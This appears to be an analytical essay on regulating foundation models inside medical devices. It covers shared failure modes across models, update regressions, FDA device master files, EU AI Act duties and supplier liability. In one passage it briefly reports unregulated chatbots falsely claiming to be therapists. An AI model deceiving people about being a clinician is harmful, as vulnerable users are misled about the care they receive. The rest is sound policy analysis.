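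Different models also fail on the same medical questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. Without reference material, more than half of the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient on each of 15 questions. All 34 got the same question wrong.

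Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical exam questions on which eight AI-generated answers agreed from the start. On three sets of questions, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a harder set for experts, 79% were. Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

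#### Hard questions or shared flaws

Models might make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text, or because some questions are hard and some wrong answers are tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the extra agreement between models shrank, and some of it reversed. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

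Their second experiment complicates that result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to agree little more than expected, because the method treated questions they all got wrong as difficult. The extra agreement appeared once the researchers added other companies' models. If nearly all models have the same flaw, this kind of analysis can make the questions it affects look hard.

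In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, with five attempts at each question. They measured how similarly two models wrote by how much a compression program could shorten one model's text with the help of the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. They corrected these scores for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but not for some questions being harder overall, so difficulty could explain part of the remaining agreement.

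When several tools fail on the same case, the cause makes no difference to a patient who is harmed, but it does affect the remedy. Developers can correct a flaw that comes from training data, while a product may have to refer a truly ambiguous scan to a doctor.

Models also differ from one another in ways that could protect patients. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* compared six recent models on clinical cases and found overall failure rates from 7.6% to 30.4%. It also reported that the two best models, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1, had the same overall rate but different weak spots. The evidence for different weak spots is thin. DeepSeek R1 failed six of 66 tests on rare diseases and Gemini 3 Pro failed four, while on another type of error DeepSeek R1 failed five of 72 tests and Gemini 3 Pro failed seven.

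### Faults that survive adaptation

A fault in a foundation model matters to a product only if it remains after the company adapts the model. The simplest adaptation is prompting, which means giving the model instructions or examples without changing the model itself.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models for gender bias, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. For 40 occupations, it measured how much each model's choice of person depended on whether the pronoun was male or female, before and after prompting. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94, so the models kept almost the same pattern of stereotypes. No prompt the researchers tried consistently reduced the bias.

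But the bias can shrink while its pattern remains. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% after simple instructions. Sivakumar and colleagues also note that earlier studies mostly found that biases did not carry over through fine-tuning. Many of those studies used an older type of language model and measured bias differently before and after fine-tuning, so they may have missed some of the transfer.

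The medical evidence is strongest for pathology, where foundation models convert microscope images of tissue into numbers that smaller programs use to classify tumours. Hospitals stain and scan tissue slightly differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that the numbers from all of them strongly reflected which hospital an image came from. A program could identify the hospital from those numbers more accurately than the type of cancer. When the tumour classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other cancers from the same hospital.

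These faults can affect many products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) warns that a foundation model that relies on a misleading clue could cause errors in every task built on it. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

Adaptation can reduce the problem, though. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that foundation models performed well across different stains and scanners when classifying rare tumours, especially if the training included a few slides with varied staining. The main fault can also lie in the downstream model. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) examined AI that reconstructs medical images before a second AI makes a diagnosis. In most cases, the reconstruction added little bias compared with what was already in the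 diagnostic model.

### What an upstream update changes

An update to a model can improve its average performance and still break something that a particular product needs. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) simulated updates by running the same prompts on three versions each of GPT-4o and a large Llama model and checking whether the answers still met a list of requirements. Most results stayed the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse.

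Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common when the prompt had not stated the requirement. For example, one update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. The model had previously met that requirement without instructions, so a company might not have known that its product depended on it.

There is also no simple way to predict which answers an update will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several updates on six sets of questions and found that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably identified the answers that had gone wrong.

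Some updates cause less damage. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive models' judgments of how well documents matched a search. With one prompt, the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a regression rate (how often the newer model loses an ability the older one had) of only 2.3%. With another prompt, regression rates were much higher for nearly every model family.

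A company's own tests can detect changes of this size much more easily than a fault that appears once in 5,000 uses. At a rate of 2.3%, rerunning 300 cases would show about seven new failures, but the company has to know to rerun them.

Some model developers may change their models without telling customers. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible example. The researchers used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge another AI system's output and measured how strongly GPT-4o's judgements influenced that system. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026, but exactly zero in all eight when they repeated the experiment in June with the same version name. They concluded that the model had changed. That is plausible, but a technical fault could also produce eight exact zeros, and the researchers stress that they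 documented only one case.

The second example is weaker. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. A change on the developer's servers could explain the single failure, but so could the model's ordinary variation.

These studies show that a manufacturer cannot treat a better average score, or an unchanged version name, as proof that its product still works as it did when the FDA reviewed it. Because they used tasks such as coding and search rather than cleared medical devices, they do not show how often an update has changed a device that patients use.

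### The argument that safety depends on use

A defender of product-by-product review can accept all of these calculations and still object that a foundation model is neither safe nor dangerous until someone uses it for something. Leaving the word "no" out of a summary of a parking fine may mean that someone has to write a letter, while leaving it out of a summary of a patient's allergies may keep the patient from getting the best antibiotic. An upstream test can count these omissions, but testers cannot judge how serious they are without knowing the use. Surgical mesh supports the objection, since a material that worked well in hernia repairs caused harm when implanted in the vagina.

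The product also affects how often the model is wrong. Wind and colleagues tested each of their 34 models in six set-ups with different reference material. With no material, the models answered 73.5% of the questions correctly and chose a high-risk wrong answer to 12.0%. With a short, accurate explanation written by a clinician, they answered 94.1% correctly and made high-risk errors on 2.6%. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanation raised the high-risk error rate to 3.5%.

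Higher average accuracy did not always make the models safer. Their accuracy rose from 76.0% with a simple search to 78.1% when they received a report from an AI system that had searched a radiology website in several steps, but confident, dangerous errors also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. The set-up explained 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family explained 9% and 8%.

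How many cases are missed also depends on the people who use the product. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of tumours and the software also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same tumours, they still miss 10%. The software's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing it alone cannot distinguish them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that hospitals must therefore test clinicians and models on the same cases. It also notes that a language model may pick up clinicians' habits of thought from medical writing, which would make their mistakes overlap more.

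The upstream developer cannot run all these tests. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that the developer is unlikely to predict the risks of every modification its customers might make. Some modifications weaken the developer's safeguards. For example, further training on a hospital's notes could unintentionally make a model less likely to tell patients to see a doctor.

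The argument rules out relying on upstream tests alone, but it doesn't show that testing finished products is enough. Wind and colleagues' results also overstate how much the set-up would matter in practice, because their clinician knew the correct answers when writing the explanations, which would be impossible in a real product. In the set-ups that a real product could use, average accuracy varied only from 73.5% to 78.1%. Model families also varied greatly internally, with sizes from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the small share for family does not mean that the choice of model hardly matters.

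Some of the worst questions drew dangerous answers whatever the set-up. Averaged over all six set-ups, several produced high-risk answers from more than 60% of the models.

### Which test finds which hazard

Upstream tests work best for faults that appear in many uses and that testers can recognise without knowing the use. For example, a model may drop the word "no" when it summarises long notes. The developer can run 30,000 notes of all lengths through the model, compare each summary with the original, and repeat the test before every update. A single company testing 300 cases would probably miss the fault.

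Other hazards exist only in the finished product. Suppose a model correctly copies a patient's weight from a note as 154 pounds, and the product passes the number to a dose calculator that expects kilograms. The patient, who weighs 70 kilograms, receives 2.2 times the right dose. No test of the model would find this error, because the model made no mistake, but running a few cases with known correct doses through the finished product would find it. The same is true of a warning that doctors overlook because it appears at the bottom of the screen.

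The hospital signals in pathology models need both kinds of test. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) showed why in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, using six foundation models and four sets of tissue slides, each set from two hospitals. They trained classifiers on top of the models and varied how closely the diagnosis matched the hospital in the training slides. The link ranged from none to complete, where one hospital supplied all the slides with one diagnosis and the other supplied the rest, so a classifier could get the right answer in training just by recognising the hospital. The test slides had no such link.

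Accuracy fell as the link in the training slides grew stronger, though by very different amounts. For telling two types of breast cancer apart, the researchers averaged accuracy over all strengths of the link. With the same type of classifier, the models CONCH and KAIKO scored 88.8 and 61.7, where guessing scores about 50. The score reflects both general accuracy and resistance to the hospital signal, so differences in resistance may not explain the whole gap. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons.

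An upstream test can show that a model's output reveals which hospital a slide came from, but not whether this will mislead a particular product, because that depends on the slides the company trains the product on. The company's own test can also miss the problem. If its test slides come from the same two hospitals, with the same link between hospital and diagnosis, the shortcut will still work and the classifier will seem excellent. To find the fault before it affects patients, the company has to know that the model's output reveals the hospital, and then test on slides from hospitals where the shortcut fails.

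## The FDA's idea of a master file for foundation models

A company can test its product for a model's faults much better if it knows what they are, but often only the model's developer knows them. Makers of physical devices have a similar problem with the parts they buy. A supplier may be willing to show the FDA how it makes a material, but not to show a customer who could copy the process or pass it to a rival. The FDA therefore lets suppliers send it confidential information directly, in a device master file. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked whether developers of foundation models could do the same.

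### How an ordinary master file works

The supplier, called the holder, writes the file and sends it to the FDA's device centre, which gives it a number. According to the FDA's *Device Master Files*, a file can cover a factory's procedures, the formula and specifications of a material, packaging, or results from laboratory or patient studies. The agency has no list of required contents, but it rejects a file that lacks substance or contains nothing that could reasonably count as confidential.

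A device maker that wants to rely on the file asks the holder for a letter of authorisation. The letter gives the file's number and names the device. The maker includes it in its own submission, such as a 510(k). FDA reviewers can then read the file when they review that device, but the maker can't see it. The holder can write letters for any number of customers. It can't withdraw permission once the FDA has consulted the file and approved the customer's application.

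Master files are voluntary, and the FDA neither approves nor refuses them, according to its draft guidance *Cross-Center Master Files* (2025). The agency usually begins reviewing a file when it receives a submission that cites it. It ordinarily doesn't review later additions on their own either.

Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA's idea for foundation models resembles the way it handles drug capsules. Suppose one company makes gel capsules, which a second company fills with a painkiller and a third with an antibiotic. The capsule maker won't give its recipe to either customer, but the FDA needs it to assess both drugs. The capsule maker therefore files the recipe with the FDA and writes each customer a letter of authorization. When either customer applies, a reviewer reads the same recipe and considers whether the capsule suits that customer's drug.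 The FDA may accept both drugs without approving the capsule itself. According to Johnson's FDA presentation *Letters of Authorization* (2026), the law doesn't require such a file for a drug, and the agency can't open one without a letter.

Under the device system, a master file holder that plans to change its product must first tell its customers, who could otherwise sell a device that differs from the one the FDA reviewed. An incomplete or inaccurate file can weaken a customer's submission, even though the customer can't check the file.

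The FDA also suggests master files when several different products use the same material or process, such as a sterilisation method. A hazard in that material or process could affect all of those products, but reviewers consult the file for one product at a time.

### From capsules to models

In November 2024 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting, on generative AI. In its briefing paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA observed that developers typically don't create foundation models for one product or intend them as medical devices. A device may therefore send requests to a model that is not a device. The FDA also noted that a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report could use the same model.

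In the briefing paper, the FDA used the term "generative AI device" only for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. This also supports the most likely explanation of why the government doesn't count UpDoc's insulin app as a generative AI device.

According to RAPS, panel members debated whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that use the products should be accountable for them. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the meeting, AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

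The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. Experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, including some that falsely claim to be therapists. These chatbots can run on the same models as regulated devices, but their makers don't apply to the FDA, so they would have no reason to cite a master file.

Before its 2026 discussion paper, the FDA had already suggested using the master file programme for a model that is a component of another company's device. It did so in its minutes of a 2024 meeting with the consultancy Innolitics, according to the firm's *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Since the programme already exists and has no required contents, a developer could probably file today.

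What the discussion paper adds is a list of what the FDA might want. A model developer, or a cloud platform that offers models, could voluntarily send the kind of information that developers put in a model card, a summary of what a model can do and where it fails. The items on the list differ in how much they could reveal about a model that drops "no" from long medical notes:

| Suggested content | What a reviewer could learn about the dropped "no" |
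|---|---|
| Architecture | Very little |
| Origin of the training data | Perhaps whether the model saw many long medical notes |
| Known limitations and failures in health care | The fault itself, if the developer knows of it and reports it |
| Results on health benchmarks, including for patient subgroups | Whether the developer tested long notes |
| Guardrails (built-in restrictions on what the model does) | Whether the developer has added a check |
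| Commitments to give notice of updates | Whether makers would hear of a new version that could cause or cure the fault |
| Availability of audit logs | Whether anyone could later find the affected notes |

Submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective for its intended users and setting. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the model's benchmark results alone are unlikely to establish this, which is consistent with Wind and colleagues' finding that accuracy depended heavily on the reference material.

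The comparison with capsules is weakest on what the file contains. A reviewer can recognise an unsafe dye in a capsule recipe, but nobody can tell from a model's architecture that it will drop a word after page ten. The useful items are the known failures and test results, which the developer may be least eager to share.

The FDA recognises this problem and asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a developer could attract device companies by being open, and a single file would save it from answering the same questions for each customer. But the FDA may inspect a holder's facilities while it reviews a customer's device, and it protects only the holder's trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public disclosure. A list of known failures fits those categories less obviously than a formula. A file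 that is frank about a model's failures could also make the model look worse than a rival with no file, unless reviewers ask harder questions about devices whose model developers have disclosed nothing.

### Updates, and monitoring in exchange for evidence

The FDA's discussion paper mentions contracts and technical controls as ways for device makers to detect upstream updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Device makers can't read the master file, so a developer's promise there to announce updates would be of limited use to them unless their contracts also included it.

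In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a performance test that the device maker repeats every night would be enough to catch a cloud company changing its model without warning. A change control plan could cover some updates, though the FDA acknowledges that makers may find it hard to specify changes to generative AI in advance.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap in the current quality rules. After a product's release, a design change triggers new verification, but a product that uses generative AI can drift without any distinct change.

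The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. It describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat its benchmark tests on a schedule and whenever the model changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The maker could watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients, data or the model change.

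Innolitics argues strongly for exchanging studies before sale for monitoring afterward. A study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells these services, but its point about the limits of a single study is sound for a product that keeps changing.

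Sampling helps less with a rare fault. Suppose a product summarises 1,000 notes a day, its model drops "no" from one note in 5,000, and clinicians check 200 summaries a month. Over a year the fault would occur about 73 times. The clinicians would check 2,400 summaries and have a 38% chance of checking at least one with the fault, compared with 6% for a test of 300 notes before sale. Clinicians and pre-sale testers could both easily overlook a single missing "no" among ordinary mistakes, and a pattern across products would show up only if someone compared the companies' records.

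A shared model also makes the exchange riskier, because the devices the FDA accepted with extra uncertainty could all turn out to have the same fault. Predicate chains could make this worse, because a later device could name one of these devices as its predicate before monitoring has produced any results. Aidoc's aortic tool, for example, had two descendants within nine months.

The FDA has suggested something similar before, in guidance on premarket approval and De Novo classification, where it said that data collected after sale might settle remaining questions about effectiveness. That guidance didn't cover 510(k) clearance. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

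### Where a fault would come to light

Whether a master file would expose the missing "no" depends on who knows about it.

If the developer knows, it can add the fault to its file. The next time a device maker cites the file, the reviewer could ask for test results on long notes, perhaps without revealing the reason. Devices that the FDA has already cleared would not benefit automatically, since staff ordinarily don't read an addition until a new submission refers to the file. The usual duty to notify customers may not apply either, because it covers changes to the product and the model has not changed. If the developer has no file, or leaves the fault out, the FDA won't learn about the fault through this system.

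Once a reviewer notices the fault, the file could help the FDA find the affected devices, a task that took months in the heparin case. Every submission that relies on the file includes a letter with the file's number, so the FDA could in principle search its records for that number. The holder would also know whom it had authorised. The search would miss makers that obtained clearance without citing the file, and perhaps those that use the model through a cloud platform with its own file. It would also miss the contract summariser and the insurance tool, because their makers never applied to the FDA.

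If a device maker discovers the fault, the file may stay unchanged, because only its holder can amend it. The maker might tell the developer, or it might just program its product to split long notes into short ones. The maker's FDA reviewer would see the problem if the maker described it in a submission. Otherwise the record would stay in the company's quality files, where FDA inspectors could find it. A second maker that cited the same master file would get no warning. If the fault harmed a patient, the injury report might describe a wrong summary without naming the model.

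A master file can't include a fault that nobody knows about. In 2007, heparin suppliers could have filed complete and honest test results, and every batch would have passed, because the standard tests did not detect the contaminant. A file would have been more useful in April 2008, when the FDA had to ask almost 100 companies which of their devices contained heparin. The FDA could have answered part of that question immediately from the letters citing a supplier's file.

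The FDA's ideas about testing may matter more than the master file for detecting unknown faults. The agency asks whether independent organisations could maintain hidden test sets and carry out some of the assessment. A common test, like fixed performance criteria, could show which products make the same mistakes. The letters of authorisation could then show whether those products used the same model.

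### What commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reported more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, consulted both foundation model developers and device makers for its comment, so the comment is a joint position and doesn't show what any one developer would disclose. The Chamber supports the FDA's suggestion of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. But it doesn't want this to become "a de facto new classification system", and it asks for clear criteria with worked examples from different medical fields. It also objects to the FDA's plan to assess a device's general competence,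 somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs, which would show where the device is and isn't reliable.

Task-specific tests should be good at finding faults in a product. But if each maker chose its own tasks and test cases, the FDA would have more trouble spotting a fault that several products share. The Chamber has asked the FDA to develop its standards with industry and standards bodies, which could solve this if it led to a common test.

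Groups that represent health care providers want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they argue, a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This is a strong argument against leaving the evaluation to doctors, but it doesn't settle how to divide the work between the company that trained the model and the company that built the device, since each can examine things the other can't. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

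In September interviews, Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, considered guidance specific to generative AI helpful but not critical, while UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, wanted the FDA to lead because companies could otherwise face a patchwork of rules. When the FDA had earlier asked how to monitor AI devices in use, device companies urged it to rely on existing rules, while patients called for stronger reporting, according to MedTech Dive.

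Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, called for the FDA to look beyond devices and increase oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but told MedTech Dive "that's not always happening".

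A spokesperson for the health department said in September that the paper would inform future guidance, and the device centre has since made guidance on generative AI a priority for fiscal 2027. Covington warns that a formal policy could still take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance came years later. In the meantime, it authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law. A master file for a foundation model could likewise first appear in support of a single device, and the public might not know because its contents would be confidential.

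## Duties placed directly on model developers

A developer can decline to open a master file, but the European Union requires developers to provide some of the same information. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates finished AI systems and, separately, the "general-purpose AI models" inside them. The Act uses this term for foundation models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

### What a developer must tell product builders

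Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, give product builders enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. An annex to the Act lists the minimum that product builders should receive, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, the type and origin of its training data, and the longest input it accepts.

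A maker of note-summarising software would learn from this list that a 30-page note fits into the model, but not that the model drops the word "no" after page ten. The general duty to explain limitations could cover this fault if the developer knows about it. The product builder also receives the information directly, whereas a master file goes only to FDA reviewers.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. According to the European Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Following the code does not prove compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

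Some foundation models used in medicine probably fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only reads scans, like the one behind Aidoc's triage software, would probably not qualify, even if dozens of device makers used it.

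### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through products built on those models. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

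The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out what those companies should do before releasing a model. They identify its systemic risks, test the model for them, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and release it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people.

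A model's tendency to drop "no" from medical notes meets half of the legal definition of systemic risk. The fault can spread through many products, but it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, since smaller models make such mistakes too. The code lists poor reliability as a possible source of systemic risk and public health as one of the things at stake. A developer could therefore decide to examine the fault, but nothing clearly requires the developer to do so.

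The code's rules on reporting serious incidents are more useful here. If a developer learns that its model led to a death, directly or indirectly, it has 10 days to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For serious harm to someone's health, it has 15 days. In the first report, the developer names the model and describes the chain of events. In later reports, it adds an analysis of the cause and any related pattern it has found, including near misses. Developers must also tell product builders how to report incidents to them.

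Reports about a hospital's note summariser and an insurer's claims tool could therefore reach the AI Office under the same model's name. In the United States, the FDA would receive no report about the insurance tool. But the developer has to hear of the harm first, and if a nurse notices a missing word in time, the AI Office is unlikely to hear about it unless a serious incident follows. The code also asks developers to record how companies have built the model into their systems, as far as they know, and to show this record to the AI Office on request. That would give investigators part of the kind of product list they lacked in the heparin case.

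### Who enforces the rules, and where medical devices fit

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise medical devices, and private organisations called notified bodies assess the riskier ones before sale.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but made an exception for medical devices. If a company built a diagnostic device on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the device. The two regulators can share information. Under the original Act, a national authority that cannot get the model information it needs for an investigation may ask the AI Office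 to obtain it.

Most AI devices that need a notified body count as "high-risk" under the Act, so their makers will have further duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2027, but the amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

One of these duties also binds the supplier. The maker of a high-risk system and a company that supplies an AI model for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Regulators can fine companies that fail to do so. Under US purchasing controls, the device maker must seek such an agreement, but the supplier does not have to sign one.

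The Act's duty on supplier agreements may not fully apply to medical devices. The Commission can limit this and certain other duties for products whose own laws protect people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will do so. European device law already requires makers to control their suppliers, so the Commission might consider the two equivalent, although device law does not bind the suppliers themselves.

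Legislators could also remove medical devices from most of the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move them to a list of products that follow their own sector's rules instead. The July 2026 amendments did this for machinery but not for medical devices.

Even if the duties survive in full, they will not apply to a type of device already on sale in August 2028 until its maker significantly changes the design. Like the American devices of 1976, these products will stay on the market because they were already there, but new devices will not be judged by comparison with them.

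Another provision comes closer to what the maker of a note summariser needs. If a company turns a general chatbot, which is a finished system and not just a model, into a medical device, the chatbot's original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Makers of implant materials, by contrast, had to give up their medical sales to avoid lawsuits.

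### A shortcut for similar models

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer can do less for a new model that resembles one it already considers safe. The code calls the older model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the two separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks.

A model can serve as the reference if the developer has taken it through the full risk assessment, judged its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. A model can also serve as the reference if it was on the market before the code was published. In either case, the developer must know the model's design and behaviour well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

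The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of the relevant abilities, within a negligible margin of error.
3. No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the developer need not have independent evaluators test it for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release. If it qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. The developer still has to assess the risks itself, so the rule mainly reduces outside scrutiny.

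This closely resembles substantial equivalence, but the two differ in who decides and in what happens when the older product turns out to be unsafe.

| | US device clearance | EU similar-model rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference products | Devices on sale before 28 May 1976 | Models on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 |
| What the developer or maker compares | Intended use, technology and, where needed, test results | Ways the harm could happen, benchmark scores and known differences |
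| Access to another company's older product | Often only a public summary | All the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters |
| Who decides | FDA reviewers, before sale | The developer, which justifies its decision in a report to the AI Office |
| If the older product proves unsafe | Later clearances normally stand | The developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped |

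Chains of similarity claims can form under the European rule. Suppose outside evaluators test model A, and its developer then releases model B as similar to A. The developer assesses B without outside evaluators and submits a report. Nothing in the European Commission's code prevents B from then becoming the reference for model C, which would be two steps away from the last independent test.

Drift is possible too. The code allows a negligible margin of error in the scores, and lets a developer disregard small gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. Suppose model A answers 40% of the questions on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, and the developer treats a rise of one percentage point as negligible. If each new version is compared only with the one before, the fifth could score 45%. With a new version every two months, that would take ten months, whereas five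 generations of surgical mesh took more than 20 years. The developer could prevent drift by comparing every version with A, but the code does not require this.

Developers must leave a safety margin for measurement uncertainty, which limits the danger. A new flagship model also usually scores well above the last one, so it would fail the second condition and need outside evaluation, which restarts the chain. The rule is more useful for smaller or lightly revised models.

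The European rule deals better with a reference that proves unsafe. In the United States, devices cleared by comparison with an unsafe predicate stay on sale unless someone acts against each one. Under the code, the developer has to reconsider the later model as well. A serious incident involving one model is also a reason to update the reports on similar ones. But the developer itself has to recognise that the reference is no longer safe, and the later model can stay on the market during the six months. The code does not specify whether C keeps its status if A fails and B was C's reference.

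The second condition treats a lower score as safer, so it would not protect patients from an unreliable model. That rule makes sense for the ability to plan a cyberattack. For summarising medical notes, a lower score means more mistakes, so a new version that leaves out the word "no" more often than the old one could still count as similarly safe.

### When patients can sue the supplier

Courts can also hold a developer responsible after its model has harmed someone. US courts already have a rule for suppliers of components, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, set out in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it helped substantially to integrate the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise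 the maker of the finished product is responsible.

Under the first branch, a patient harmed because a summary left out the word "no" would have to show that the model was defective, which is hard when every language model makes some mistakes and developers promise little. Under the second, the patient would look for evidence that the developer's engineers had helped to build the summariser. A developer that helps its customers test the model on long notes is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only sells access, which gives developers a reason not to help.

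A Florida case tested the rule. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. Its founders had earlier worked on conversational AI at Google. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, arguing among other things that Google had supplied a component of the app. Google replied that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app.

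In May 2025 federal district judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. She also allowed the component claim against Google, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had supplied the model or that the model was defective. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and no jury decided the question.

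The ruling makes it harder to argue that a model supplier can never be liable for another company's chatbot. But the alleged ties between the two companies were unusually close, and a developer that only sells access to thousands of businesses would have a stronger defence.

European patients will soon have a more direct claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A component maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the product its part goes into. In the earlier example of a dose calculator that read pounds as kilograms, the error was not in the model, so only the device maker would be liable. In the example of the missing "no", a patient could sue both companies, whereas the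 US law on implant materials makes patients sue the implant's manufacturer first.

In their paper on regulating downstream developers, Williams and colleagues consider clarifying tort law, the law of compensation for harm, as an alternative to new regulation. Tort law can cover risks that no rule anticipated, but it deals only with harm that has already happened and may not give companies enough reason to prevent it. Rare faults in a shared model are also hard to address this way, because a patient who received the wrong antibiotic is unlikely to learn that a model dropped a word.

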